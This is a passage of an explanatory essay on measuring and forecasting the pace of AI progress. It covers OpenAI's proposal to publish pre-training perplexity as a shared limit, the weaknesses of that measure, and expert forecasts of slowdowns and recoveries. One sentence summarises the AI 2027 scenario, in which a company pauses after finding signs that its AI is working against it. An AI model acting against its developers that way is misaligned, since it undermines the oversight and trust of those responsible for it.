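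Someone who tracked only the size of pre-training runs in 2025 would have thought progress had reversed, even though the index kept rising. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 used less compute for pre-training than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI processors at the start of that year, and a run that continued the trend of earlier GPT models would have tied up around half of them for three months. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance.

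Internal measures come closest to what an observer wants to know, but the people being measured can distort them. METR has run trials that compare how fast programmers work with and without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes efforts to improve this kind of evidence after some developers declined to take part or to include some of their work. If the people who depend most on AI refuse to work without it, the trials will understate how much AI helps. Staff surveys probably overstate it.

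In a deliberate slowdown, most of the early signs would be useless because chip orders and construction might continue throughout the pause. The turning point would be the restart of training. Companies can restart in a day and announce it later, as OpenAI did in October, when it waited three weeks. A law requiring companies to report the start of every large run would give the public more warning than financial data could.

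### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies publish the perplexity of their models after pre-training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and

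log-perplexity = average of −ln p

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column of the table converts each score to the single probability that the model would have to assign to every correct token to get that score, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

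| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit or a date.

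Perplexity is a useful measure of pace because a developer can calculate it before post-training and months before release, and because it moves in small steps instead of jumping from one product to the next. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and perplexity should show them early if it does.

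But perplexity would have missed the acceleration of 2024. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. A limit based on perplexity alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into those methods.

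The measure could also show a slowdown that isn't real. All text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above zero, and nobody knows the minimum. Suppose it is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.76 has removed a fifth of its avoidable error. For a model at 0.65, removing a fifth lowers the score by only 0.01. The curve would flatten as models approached the minimum, even if they were improving as fast as ever in other respects.

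Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both score 0.80 per token, but the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average five. The second model is better, because it needs only 0.23 bits to encode each byte of text, while the first needs 0.29. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and method of splitting text, thezvi reports. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte.

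Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how it was measured, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely. More companies would have to publish their own curves before anyone could check. Anthropic may have to wait at least until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, it had already promised an analysis of its own pace, but it did not say whether the analysis would include perplexity.

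### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have paid much more attention to when AI will reach certain abilities than to whether progress might slow and then recover. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and published its first results in November 2025. The average expert gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a scenario of slow progress, a 23% chance that it would best match one of rapid progress, and about a 50% chance that it would best match one in between. The experts answered before the acceleration of 2026, so they might give different numbers now.

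A forecast of the level in 2030 can't show whether progress slowed and then sped up along the way. The frontier ends 40 points higher after four years whether it gains 10 points every year or 5 points a year for two years and then 15 a year for two. The second case contains a slowdown and a full return to the old rate, but a forecaster would put both in the same scenario. Questions about when human-level AI will arrive have the same weakness.

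Epoch AI's 2025 study of trends to 2030 named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and extensive automation of research as a reason for faster progress. It did not estimate how likely faster progress was to follow a slowdown. One researcher on Epoch's podcast expected growth in training compute to fall from fivefold a year to between 2.5- and threefold within a few years, partly because companies would stop making their training runs longer. That forecast covers only one input to AI progress and does not predict a later recovery.

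The AI Futures Project has come closest to describing the whole sequence. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is working against it, returns to an older and safer system, and then speeds up again within months. The scenario gives no probability for that ending. The group's later Plan A also includes a stop and a restart, but it is a proposal for what governments should do.

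Individual analysts have made bolder predictions. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, when a doubling time of 3.6 months still matched the tenfold yearly growth that the post described. By contrast, Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that AI would lead the company's research in mid-2027.

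None of these forecasts or the OECD's four scenarios gives a probability that the frontier will slow down and later recover. Forecasting platforms could ask for one, but a question about whether a company will pause covers only the slowdown. They would need two questions, such as whether the frontier will gain fewer than 8 points in some year before 2030 and, if so, whether it will gain more than 12 in one of the following three years. Each question would take about a year of scores to settle, so if a slowdown began in 2028, no one could reliably tell before 2030 whether progress had recovered.
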